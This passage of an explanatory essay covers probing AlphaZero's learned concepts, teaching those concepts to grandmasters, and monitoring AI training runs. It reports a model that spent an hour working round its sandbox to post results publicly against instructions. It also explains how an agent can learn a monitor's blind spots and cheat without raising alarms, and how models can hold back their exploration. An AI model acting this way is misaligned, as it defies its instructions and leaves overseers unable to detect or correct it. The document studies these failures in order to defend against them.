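Probes predicted many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, after which their scores rose quickly. The score for predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation passed 0.75 by 64,000 steps. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. A second training run developed similarly. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so this is good evidence that self-play can arrive at human concepts independently.

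The most interesting result for drift is that, as AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats first became easier to predict from AlphaZero's network and then harder. AlphaZero may have come to evaluate threats differently, or it may have stored the same information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The probe detects the change but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

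Examining the largest prediction errors sometimes reveals their cause. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the prediction was furthest from Stockfish's real evaluation. In 12 of them the prediction was much too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to include such a capture, because its search will find it a moment later. These errors came from a difference in how the two programs divide work between evaluation and search.

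Probing has two serious limits as a way to detect drift. Someone must define each concept in advance, so an idea with no human name goes untested. And a concept that can be read from a network may play no part in its decisions. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) therefore used both probes and playing tests to study AlphaZero in the board game Hex. By the end of training, the program could use every helpful concept in the study to win games. But in 25% of the tests designed to catch useless moves, it still made moves that could not affect the result. People can prove that such moves are useless, but a strong self-play agent may have little reason to avoid them if they don't reduce its chance of winning.

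### Teaching people what AlphaZero learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that nobody had named. Their method starts from AlphaZero's search, which prefers one line of moves and rejects others. It looks for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ are the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. The weights then describe something that the preferred lines have more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

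This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that fit only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker AlphaZero network on examples of each concept and tested it on further examples. They kept a concept only if this network improved more than one trained on random positions. According to the preprint, this test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them just as well as AlphaZero's games could.

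Four top grandmasters then tried to learn what was left. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint gives the scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance left a lasting weakness near Black's king, which in one continuation let White give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the analysis.

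The puzzle sets were small. Each player had four puzzles per concept, for a total of 12 or 16 at a time, and together the four players answered about 13 of 52 correctly before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so it is unclear how much they would have improved from practice alone, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which some grandmasters mentioned in their notes but decided against. For one concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

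Even so, the experiment suggests that people can learn to understand some play that at first looks alien. It can't show how much, because the selection removed every concept that the student network failed to learn. If AlphaZero has ideas beyond human understanding, they were probably among the concepts removed. The approach is also far too slow for monitoring a training run as it happens.

### Watching a training run

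Developers now run automatic monitors while training language models that have access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power to examine the model's tool use, its reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards.

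OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use to generate their output, though the share varies considerably between tasks. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools that involves models at or above the level of a model called Sol. For its more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

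Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic has a similar system, which scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

The investigators need the whole sequence because single actions can be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's rules were to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions, found one and posted the results publicly. Trying again after a failed command is normal, so a check on one command at a time might find nothing wrong, while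 a review of the full hour makes the purpose of the attempts clear.

OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session, which OpenAI calls a trajectory. The monitor can pause the session for the user to review, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

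Small tests like this leave a lot of room for error. A monitor that catches 10 out of 10 known incidents could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

### How many alarms are real?

Serious misconduct is rare, so most alarms are false even when the detector is good. Suppose a training run has a million episodes, 10 of them bad, and the detector catches 99% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 10 bad episodes and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes 10 minutes to check, staff will need about 168 hours to find the 10 bad episodes.

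A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more bad episodes. If it catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, about 1 alarm in 12 is real, and on average one bad episode goes undetected.

A second stage can raise the share of alarms that are real. If investigators re-examine the original 1,010 alarms, clear 99% of the false ones and keep 95% of the real ones, about 10 false and 9 real alarms remain, so nearly half of those that reach a person are real. This is a good reason to build a monitor in stages, though the gain is smaller if the investigators make the same mistakes as the detector.

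Detectors that run at every token need an especially low error rate. If an episode has 10,000 tokens, a detector that wrongly flags one token per million would flag about 1% of harmless episodes, or 10,000 in the whole run. OpenAI says it made the first version of its July safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Too many false alarms may also lead reviewers to dismiss correct warnings, as human reviewers sometimes did in Anthropic's review of its training environments.

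### Learning from what the monitor finds

Developers can also use detected failures as training material. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, do this for language models that face prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The method uses ordinary reinforcement learning rather than self-play, and it works as follows:

1. A separate guard model labels the reasoning safe or unsafe at each token while the model writes.
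2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores everything up to there.
3. Later, the model has to continue from the stored text. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe, and otherwise 0.
4. New examples gradually replace the oldest, so the store keeps up with the mistakes the model currently makes.

For harmless requests, the model earns the reward only if it also doesn't refuse, because otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything. The approach resembles Go-Exploit's archive of starting positions, but it stores the model's own failures instead.

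The table shows the share of attacks resisted on WildJailbreak, a standard set of adversarial prompts. The middle column shows results for the same reinforcement learning method without the stored failures.

| Model | Before training | Without stored failures | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 94.6% |
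| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 95.1% |

Scores on mathematics hardly changed, and the models still answered nearly all the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusal. The models did much worse when the harmful intent was hard to detect. On one such test, the two DeepSeek models resisted only 23.5% and 37% of attacks, compared with 3% and 1% without the stored failures. All three models are small, and the method can store only the failures that its guard detects.

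### Training against the monitor

Subtracting reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm can teach the model to avoid alarms instead of behaving well. For example, suppose an agent cheats in two ways, one that the monitor always flags and one that it never flags. At the start, 0.9% of episodes contain the first and 0.1% contain the second. Training with the penalty removes the first, but the second still earns full reward and can spread to 10% of episodes. The agent would then cheat ten times as often as before, and the developers would receive no alarms.

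This is reward hacking with the monitor as part of the reward, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive. OpenAI warned in a July post that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. Self-play could add to the pressure, because if one copy of the agent found a blind spot that helped it win, its opponents would have to find it too or lose.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the monitor's output out of the reward. When the monitor raises an alarm, they can stop the run, find the cause and fix the task or the simulator so that the cheat no longer earns reward. They can also keep a second monitor that isn't used in training and check whether the two still agree. In Self-ReSET, the guard's output determines only where practice starts, and a separate check of the final answer provides the reward. The model could still learn to exploit that check,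 and the guard won't detect this if it has the same blind spots.

Even if developers keep the monitor out of the reward, they still select for behaviour it doesn't detect if they abandon every run that sets off alarms and continue the others. A run without alarms also doesn't prove much on its own, because models may be holding back their exploration. *Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 conference paper, found that language models can be trained to do this, although inspecting their reasoning reliably revealed it and current models did not do it unprompted.
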